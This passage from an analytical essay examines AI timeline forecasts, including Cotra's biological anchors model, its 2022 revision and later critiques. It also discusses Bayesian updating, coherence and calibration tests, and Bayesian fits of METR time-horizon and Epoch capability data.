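| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median in the table is ten times higher than the calculation above implies because Cotra made another adjustment. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, she argued, some company would already have trained TAI or at least something very profitable. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short horizon. She called the adjustment a loose approximation of a Bayesian update, so her prior already includes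 some evidence from the AI market.

She set the weights by judgement, starting with a 90% chance that the amount of computing evolution used, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon amount or less. She then directly weighted the four hypotheses that required less computing, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third, which would move most of the probability to requirements above the long-horizon anchor.

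### Converting FLOP into dates

Three trends determine when a training run becomes affordable: computing gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected algorithmic progress to halve the FLOP requirement roughly every 2.5 years.

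The medium-horizon median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. By 2025, two halvings have reduced it to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP. A dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶, and the requirement is still about 19 million times larger than that. Every 2.5 years, the three trends together shrink this gap by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Since 8⁸ is about 17 million, closing the gap takes slightly more than eight such periods, or about 20 years. The run becomes affordable in 2045, at a price of roughly $260 billion.

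For each year, the full model adds up the probability of all the computing requirements that someone could afford by then. Epoch AI lists the resulting probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the curve flattens late in the century because the model assumes algorithms stop improving after about 45 years and hardware after about 50, which leaves only economic growth. Cotra also assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if it needed more computing than evolution had used.

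These are probabilities that enough computing power is affordable, not that TAI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of TAI by 2030. Her overall forecast was otherwise close to the model's, with a median of 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. But the model's output depended heavily on its inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while her aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036.

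### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She inferred that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. She derived this ratio from the change in her own view, so it describes the size of the revision but cannot justify it.

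New data played a fairly small part. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already thought it 80% likely that this would continue far enough to produce TAI. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, and she was unsure how much weight to give that. Other evidence pointed towards later dates. People had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" results suggested that the need for training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8.

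She also changed the model's inputs. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. In the worked example above, correcting this brings the date forward by less than three years, to 2042. She gave explicit weight to a brain-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with a training horizon of only about a second. She also argued that research and spending should respond to AI's commercial success and to AI's own help with research, whereas the 2020 model had extended past trends. Including this feedback would require changing the model's structure, because a fixed growth rate can't represent it, whatever its value.

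Her most important reason was a changed view of what AI has to achieve. In 2020 she thought TAI would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, the ten years of work that might remain before AI could automate science would take one year. A smaller model can meet this lower bar. It may also need only short training examples, because an AI that writes code for AI research does not have to learn entirely new skills as efficiently as a person does. Replacing the medium horizon with the short one moves the date in the worked example from 2045 to 2035, a much larger effect than the price correction.

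Cotra could have reached this view in 2020, since it depends on an argument rather than a measurement. It also means the two medians describe slightly different milestones, so part of the ten-year shift comes from a change in what she was forecasting.

### Does biology constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AI sooner, attacked the approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors because the computing that brains or evolution used need not resemble what a machine built on other principles would use. He also expected a change of method too fundamental to count as steady algorithmic progress. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could by 1920. Yudkowsky gave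 few dates of his own, though Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific weaknesses sceptics name, but values the method for the limits it puts on the date. The evolution anchor shows how this could work. If natural selection produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers should be able to do the same with that amount, and a better method would only let them do it sooner. Cotra pointed out that evolution was wasteful, with populations far larger than the search required and very noisy feedback. AlphaStar used less computation than evolution used in a single second, yet it could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

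This defence supports only part of the forecast. An upper limit on the computing required also sets an upper limit on the date, but that date is late. Under the evolution anchor alone, the probability of TAI does not reach 50% until about 2090. The defence cannot support the model's median of 2052 or its low probability of TAI before 2031. Those depend mostly on the brain-sized networks, which have 65% of the weight, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against them. The objection is much weaker against the claim that TAI will probably arrive this century, because a new method could only make it arrive sooner.

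Alexander writes that by 2026 no such new method had appeared, and AI had continued to improve mainly through more computing power. He still credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to find something better.

### Which inputs missed

Alexander's retrospective uses a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 using data from Epoch AI. It tracks effective computing, the amount of computing in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied that this would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. At those rates, the gap would be more than 200-fold after five years.

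Cotra was close on hardware prices and on spending. She made a bold spending forecast, expecting the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy, expected about $35 million by the end of 2024. She did not account for developers running their training for longer, but about three quarters of the gap in effective computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the rate of algorithmic progress.

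| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Time to halve the FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | 1.3-fold | about 30 months |
| Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them in 2025 | 3.0-fold | about 8 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | about 7 months |

Cotra started from the OpenAI result on ImageNet in the first row, which Davidson also used, but assumed slower progress. Her reason was that image recognition had clear benchmarks that many researchers were trying to beat, whereas nobody could yet directly reduce the computing power needed to train TAI. This adjustment accounts for roughly a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from the ImageNet figure itself, which measured the computing power needed to match a system from 2012. That had become an easy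 task, and Alexander cites later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component.

The highest estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which compares the computing power used in training with time horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales and is about the same for both families. Combining this with a theoretical model gives the 3.5-fold rate, which agrees with a separate estimate from 2024. Neither this rate nor Epoch AI's figure measures progress towards TAI, so Cotra's worry that tasks with good benchmarks improve unusually fast could still be right, even though her estimate for the systems developers actually built was much too low.

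If algorithms had improved threefold a year from 2020, the training run in the worked example would become affordable in 2032 instead of 2045. If the computing power used in the largest runs also grew 3.6-fold a year from 2025, the date would be 2030. Crox also got 2030 from a different calculation, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model of AI automating AI research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which extends Cotra's. Davidson's original median was 2043.

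Alexander counts this as a success for the method because 2030 fits what many forecasters now expect. But those expectations are also unresolved forecasts, so the match shows only that the method agrees with current opinion. The evidence so far covers a handful of related trends over about five years. It shows that one input was far too low and two were roughly right, but not whether TAI takes 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP.

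Alexander rejects the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. This confuses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a trained system can do, with Cotra's, which is the length of the examples a system trains on. If systems trained mostly on short examples can do long tasks, that supports the short-horizon anchor. Alexander argues more convincingly that the choice of horizon matters less than it seemed to. The short- and medium-horizon medians differ by a factor of 3,000. Growth at the rates in the worked example would take almost ten years to cover that gap, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would take less than three and a half.

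### What splitting the forecast into components achieved

Because Cotra had published a separate number for each input, Crox could find the one that failed without waiting for TAI. If she had given only a median of 2050, nobody could have told whether she was wrong about spending, hardware or algorithms. But separate numbers help only if somebody checks them. None of the reasons in Cotra's 2022 update was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed, although a commenter asked her about newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year. Her median moved earlier mostly for other reasons.

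Combining the components into one curve also hid some of the uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that several key inputs were single numbers, so the final distribution did not reflect uncertainty about them. It argued for a wider distribution and, because of slower hardware progress, a later one. The case for a wider distribution has held up better than the case for a later one. In the worked example, letting the halving time for algorithms range from 8 to 30 months would have spread the date over 2032 to 2045. According to Alexander, Cotra's published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

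Anyone who corrects the model is as free to choose its assumptions as Cotra was when she built it. The faster algorithmic progress alone moves the worked example to 2032, close to current opinion. Adding her 2022 price correction and the short horizon moves it to 2026. Each change can be reasonably defended, and the calculation can't determine which ones to make. A forecaster who stops correcting once the date looks plausible has chosen the answer by judgement, even though every step of the arithmetic is explicit.

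## What does strict Bayesian updating do with new evidence?

When Cotra revised her forecast, she could change any part of her model, including what AI had to achieve to count as transformative. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because the forecaster fixes the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods in advance. The forecaster can then update only on evidence to which the hypotheses already assigned a probability, which excludes much of what people have learned about AI since 2020.

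### Six more years without AGI

Davidson's calculations assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. If it has still not arrived by the end of 2026, there are 70 failed years instead of 64, and 10 years remain until the end of 2036 instead of 16. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 (1 − 71/81), down from 20%. With Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is 2.6% (1 − 369/379), down from 4.2%.

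Most of this fall occurs because six of the sixteen years in which AGI could have arrived are over. Updating on those six failures changes the forecast very little. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave AGI a 13.3% chance of arriving within ten years, and the failures since then lower the ten-year chance only to 12.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it falls from 2.68% to 2.64%.

At the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubled about ten times in those six years. Both forecasts would be the same if the time horizon had not grown at all. Each hypothesis in the model is a yearly chance of success, p, and it gives only the probability that AGI arrives in a given year. None of the hypotheses gives a probability for an AI completing a two-hour programming task, so Bayes' rule can't be used to update the forecast when one does.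 Davidson's versions that count research or computing respond to growth in those inputs, but they also leave out what the resulting systems can do.

A forecaster who wants to add this evidence needs a likelihood ratio. Suppose the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The odds under Davidson's version rise from 10:369 to 100:369, which is a 21% chance. With a ratio of three, the chance is 7.5%. The succession rules don't help the forecaster choose between three and ten. If the forecaster chooses the ratio after watching the progress, the answer is mostly unstructured judgement, even though the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to calculate it.

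### Updating a rate of progress

Strict updating works better when the hypotheses are about the quantity that people measure. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many times a year the time horizon doubles. The prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.8 (roughly one doubling every seven months) and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new measurement gives 4.1 (roughly one doubling every three months), with a standard error of 0.5. The two spreads are invented for the example.

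For normal distributions, Bayes' rule takes an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the squared standard deviation. The prior has a precision of 1/0.3² = 11.1, and the measurement has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4. The posterior mean is

(11.1 × 1.8 + 4 × 4.1) / (11.1 + 4) ≈ 2.4,

and its standard deviation is 1/√15.1, or about 0.26. The forecaster now expects one doubling every five months.

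The forecaster had expected a result near 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58, so the measurement of 4.1 was almost four standard deviations away. The chance of a gap at least that large was roughly 1 in 12,000. Yet the posterior is narrower than the prior, and it would be just as narrow after any other measurement of the same precision.

| Measured doublings a year | Distance from expectation, in standard deviations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
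|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| 8.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 0.26 |

The formula for the posterior spread contains only the two input spreads, so disagreement between the prior and the measurement cannot widen it. Most people who expected 1.8 and measured 4.1 would suspect something was wrong with the prior, the measurement or both. Here the posterior's 95% interval is 1.9 to 2.9, entirely below the measurement's interval of 3.1 to 5.1. The posterior mean also depends heavily on the invented spreads. If the prior had a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean would be 3.2.

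### Coherence and predictable changes of mind

Bayesian reasoning mainly guarantees coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance and no AGI by 2036 an 80% chance is incoherent, because the two add up to 110%. Changing them to 25% and 75% lowers the total Brier loss from 1.13 to 1.125 if AGI arrives by then and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it does not. Every incoherent forecast has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever happens. But 1% and 99% are coherent too, so coherence alone does little to narrow down when AGI will arrive.

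Before seeing new evidence, a forecaster can list each possible result and the belief it would lead to. If they plan to update by Bayes' rule, coherence over time requires the average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely they consider each result, to equal their present belief. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The fall from 20% to 12% under Laplace's rule satisfies this condition even though it was easy to predict. At the end of 2020, the rule gave an 8.5% chance that AGI would arrive within six years, which would have raised the probability of AGI by 2036 to 100%. There was a 91.5% chance that AGI would not arrive in that time and the probability would drop to 12.3%. The average, 0.085 × 100% + 0.915 × 12.3%, is the original 20%. So a forecaster can often predict the direction of an update, as long as a small chance of a large move the other way balances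 it.

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to fears of an existential catastrophe from AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people became more worried whenever an impressive new system came out, even if they had expected it to be impressive. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that a future system will be "scary smart" and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today must therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Saying 10% because the danger still feels distant would be incoherent.

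Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once such systems existed. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

The rule also means that a probability has at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold, since otherwise the average future belief would exceed the present one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance but would say 50% if next year's systems could complete month-long projects. To be consistent, the forecaster must think there is at most a 10% chance of such systems next year. If such systems seem more likely than that, the 5% is too low or the 50% is too high.

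This condition applies only to people who trust their future judgement. In Carlsmith's example, someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane takes off, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. The condition also doesn't require anyone to defend an old estimate. If the estimate was simply bad, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and changing it.

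A belief can also rise predictably for a while without any mistake. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is large enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so halfway along. There is therefore an 80% chance that they see no sign and the risk rises to 10%. People who expect AGI but think it will probably be safe may similarly expect to worry somewhat more as it approaches, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need some other explanation.

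The martingale condition applies to probabilities and expected values, but not to medians. Under Davidson's version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median arrival date moves from 2383 at the end of 2020 to 2395 at the end of 2026, and keeps moving later until AGI arrives. So a forecaster may be coherent even if their published median moves in the same direction several times.

### Testing a record of changes

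Even without knowing what evidence a forecaster saw, one can check whether the forecaster's changes of mind look Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, do this by comparing how much a belief moves with how much certainty it gains. If π is the probability at a given time, they define

movement = the sum of all squared changes, (π_next − π)²,

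uncertainty = π(1 − π).

Uncertainty is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a single step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2π − 1)(π − π_next). The martingale condition makes the expected value of π − π_next zero, so the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is also zero.

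Their opening example is a woman who puts the probability of a Republican election victory at 35%, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34² = 0.21. She has changed her mind a lot and ended up slightly less certain, with her uncertainty rising from 0.2275 to 0.2464. This is suspicious, but it could happen to a Bayesian who received conflicting news.

A forecaster's belief about a single question must move a lot before bad luck can be ruled out. If a belief starts at 50% and the question eventually resolves, a Bayesian's total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) should average 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. They believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. The formula that gives 2.69 gives a limit of 2.48 for a belief that starts at 30%. A forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2030 kept swinging between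 30% and 60% would pass that limit only after 28 swings. Too little movement on one question doesn't show that a forecaster isn't Bayesian, since a Bayesian may grow more certain in many tiny steps.

The test is much more useful when applied to many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters, who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to the Bayesian standard once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from giving earlier evidence too little weight, and researchers cannot always tell from the test which one occurred.

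One explanation may be that much news is weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. If this holds for AI forecasters, they will overreact to a single product launch or benchmark score and underreact to strong evidence.

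A series of expected dates is not enough to apply the test. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, even one that swings wildly, could come from a Bayesian, because the possible outcomes might be even further apart. To judge whether a ten-year change in an expected AGI date is too large, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. This is another reason to publish probabilities for several dates instead of one central estimate.

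### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

A forecaster can pass a test of movement and still be inaccurate. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, a result he regarded as destructive for the theory of coherence. His forecaster predicts a sequence of events, such as rain each day, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. According to the forecaster's own prior, events given a 30% chance are certain to happen 30% of the time in the long run.

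As Oakes (1985) emphasises, this certainty comes from the forecaster's initial prior, so it provides no independent evidence of calibration. A forecaster with a terrible model gets the same reassurance as one with a good model. A forecaster who turns out to be badly calibrated over a very long run has seen something to which their prior gave zero probability, so they cannot learn from it by conditioning. Oakes proved that no prior guarantees calibration for every possible sequence of events. For example, if an event happens whenever the forecaster gives it less than 50%, and otherwise does not happen, every probability the forecaster states will be badly wrong.

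Dawid's limited reassurance often doesn't apply to AI forecasters, because they make many long-range forecasts before learning any outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without feedback, a forecaster who considers events interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also consider them independent. Suppose someone gives ten AI milestones a 30% chance each, and thinks that either all of them will happen because progress continues or none will because it stalls. The observed frequency will then be 0% or 100%, so the forecaster knows in advance that the forecasts will look badly calibrated, even if 30% is exactly right.

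### What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

*Divisible Updating* notes that, as data accumulate, Bayesian beliefs converge on the truth if the model is correctly specified, meaning that one of its hypotheses describes the process that produces the data. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if none does, the posterior concentrates, under fairly general conditions, on the hypothesis closest to the true process. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra logarithmic loss from forecasting with that hypothesis instead of the truth.

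Suppose the true rate was 1.8 doublings a year for a long time and then changed to 4.1, but every hypothesis assumes a constant rate. The forecaster collects 100 measurements, half from each period, each with a standard error of 0.5. With the earlier prior, the posterior has a mean of about 2.9 and a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the forecaster is almost certain of a rate that was never correct. At 2.9 doublings a year, the time horizon grows about 7.5-fold in a year, while at the new rate it grows 17-fold. The standard deviation reflects uncertainty about which constant rate fits best, but not about whether the rate is constant. Testing for this kind of failure therefore requires something besides the posterior.

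### Averaging models and discounting data

A forecaster can reduce the danger by including more than one model from the start and updating their weights with Bayes' rule, as Davidson does in his mixture of succession rules. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

The result can differ greatly from a simple average. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to the version with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of 70 failures in a row was 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule and 81% under the other version. By the end of 2026, the weight on Laplace's rule would have fallen from 50% to 1.7%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 would be 2.8%, close to the 2.6% from the second version alone. Averaging the two current forecasts equally would give 7.5%, but would not account for how badly Laplace's rule had predicted the past.

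Averaging also helps with the surprising measurement of 4.1 doublings a year. Suppose the forecaster had given a 1% chance to a period of rapid growth, with a rate near 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The measurement is about 1,950 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the original prior, so the hypothesis rises from 1% to 95% probability, and the mean forecast becomes about 4.0 instead of 2.4. But this works only if the forecaster thought of rapid growth beforehand, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero. If all the models in the average are wrong, Berk's result also applies to the average, and the weight usually ends up on the least bad model.

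Another partial remedy is to use a tempered likelihood, which is the ordinary likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as a fraction of one. This is useful if the observations repeat each other in ways the model does not account for.

METR's data contain this kind of repetition, because it runs each AI several times on the same task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if the runs were independent, but 83% are. Their model therefore includes a correlation between runs, which reduces the weight of tasks with many repeats. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, ten runs would carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. The model uses maximum likelihood rather than tempered Bayesian updating, but the effect is similar.

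Tempering does not help when the prior is wrong. In the rate example, raising the measurement's likelihood to the power of one half gives a posterior mean of 2.15 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The forecast is slightly less confident than without tempering, but it moves even less towards the new measurement. If the rate really has risen to about 4, tempering makes the forecast worse.

### Bayesian fits of the time-horizon data

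The most detailed published Bayesian analysis of METR's data shows how much depends on the choice of hypotheses. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes people but can differ between tasks of the same length. The analysis tries four trends for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

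With the straight line, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1 months). A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its priors are right. The four shapes fit almost equally well, each with a Brier loss of about 0.067, but their forecasts differ widely.

| Trend in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month: mean date (95% interval) | 50% horizon reaches 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
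|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its shape is correct. A forecaster who wants a single answer has to put weights on the shapes, and since the data barely favour any of them, the posterior weights will be close to the prior weights. The author also tried a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite on a certain date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the measurements gave almost no information about it.

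AI coding tools chose all of the priors, and the author judged them "reasonable enough" without testing how much other choices would change the results. The intervals are also too narrow because the model treats each task's human completion time as exactly known. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

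Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's for recent leading systems. The other analysis put the 80% horizon of what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 minutes, against METR's 42. Two careful Bayesian analyses can therefore differ more than tenfold in their estimates for an existing system. Barry suspected that much of the difference came from how the models handled estimated task times. He calculated these horizons using only tasks that people had actually completed, whereas the other model counted errors in the estimates as real variation in difficulty.

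Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, extended the published model with measurement error in the human times and a trend that can bend once. The fitted trend bent in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterwards. He combined the models by stacking, which chooses weights according to how well the combined forecast predicts data left out of the fit. The bent line got 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win" because the bent and straight lines fit almost equally well. Averaging the models cannot correct their shared assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be wrong for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

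METR's published intervals come from a bootstrap rather than a Bayesian model. The bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples of the data and recalculates the horizon each time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include, but it does not give forecasters a probability distribution to update. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that its author had not yet explored Bayesian models thoroughly but thought they probably would not move the estimates outside the existing intervals.

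*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for accelerations in the Epoch Capabilities Index with a method it calls "fairly *ad hoc*", which often raised false alarms on simulated data. A Bayesian method would need a prior for how often accelerations happen, and that prior would at least make the trade-off between false alarms and missed accelerations explicit.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their Bayesian model multiplies two components, the ability of the underlying language model and the gain from training it to reason step by step. In their preferred version, each follows an S-shaped curve. Their priors for the parameters are wide normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The first component's growth starts to slow in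 November 2024 and the second's in June 2026.

Even with those wide priors, choosing S-shaped curves is a very strong assumption. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that, without a major breakthrough, their model always leads to a plateau. No measurements could make this version predict endless exponential growth, just as none could make METR's exponential predict a plateau. They present the model as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

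They also fitted a single S-shaped curve without Bayesian methods, which put the start of the slowdown in June 2025. Its squared error was much smaller than that of METR's exponential, but they measured error in hours and minutes instead of on a logarithmic scale, so the few longest horizons dominated the comparison. An S-shaped curve like this levels off at twice the height it has when growth starts to slow. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly four or five hours. By May 2026, METR's estimates had reached 16 hours, the longest horizon its tasks could reliably measure, so the single curve was wrong within a year. The two-part model is harder to reject, because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

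## When should a surprise change the model itself?

In the rate example, a forecaster expected the time horizon to double 1.8 times a year, measured 4.1, and updated to a posterior mean of 2.4. A forecaster can respond to a miss that large in four ways, which lead to very different forecasts.

| Response | What the forecaster concludes | Doublings a year | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
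| Accept the miss as noise | The measurement was a fluke | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Update a parameter | The model is right, but the rate is higher than expected | 2.4 | 5.3-fold |
| Reweight known models | A rival model that had seemed unlikely is probably right | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| Add a hypothesis | None of the models on the list is right | Depends on the hypothesis | Depends on the hypothesis |

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update a parameter or reweight models, and the forecast will barely change if the measurement error is large. But the rule has no step for adding a new hypothesis, and a forecaster who relies on it alone gets no warning that one is missing.

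### Predictive checks

A predictive check can give that warning. The forecaster calculates how improbable the observed data were under the model's own forecast. In an influential 1980 version, the statistician George Box used the posterior to estimate a model's parameters, assuming the model was right, and used the predictive distribution, which is fixed before the data arrive, to criticise that assumption. In the rate example, the measurement was 3.9 predictive standard deviations from the forecast. Under the model, a gap at least that large had a chance of about 1 in 12,000, so the model fails the check badly.

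Statisticians also use posterior predictive checks, which compare the data with what the model predicts after being fitted to them. These checks are more lenient because they use the data twice. In the example, the fitted model predicts a new measurement with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.56. The observed 4.1 is only 3.0 standard deviations away, and a gap at least that large has a chance of about 1 in 380.

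Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models is crucial to good Bayesian work but falls outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which equates learning with shifting probability among hypotheses. They complain that this theory has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking any of them. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's alternative "falsificationist Bayesianism", in which statisticians build a model with Bayesian methods, try hard to refute it, and modify it if they succeed.

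Epoch AI's data allow a check of this kind on real AI systems. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate ECI trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It used only models that set a record for their kind, and published a 90% interval for the next record score on each trend. In mid-September 2024, the interval for non-reasoning models ran from about 127 to 138. The first two reasoning models, o1-mini at 136.6 and o1-preview at 135.8, both fell inside it. By mid-December, the interval was 129 to 139, and o1 scored above it at 142.7. The check would therefore have given no warning in September 2024 and a clear one three months later. But this result relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the non-reasoning trend to data up to February 2025 and already knew which models to leave out.

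### Is a wide mixture enough?

A strict Bayesian can reply that improbable data alone are not a reason to reject a model. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, but people do not conclude after every sequence that the coin is unfair. A result counts against a model only if it was more probable under some rival model. Forecasters who can think of rivals should therefore include them from the start and compare them using Bayes' rule. On this view, a separate check adds nothing if the mixture of models is wide enough.

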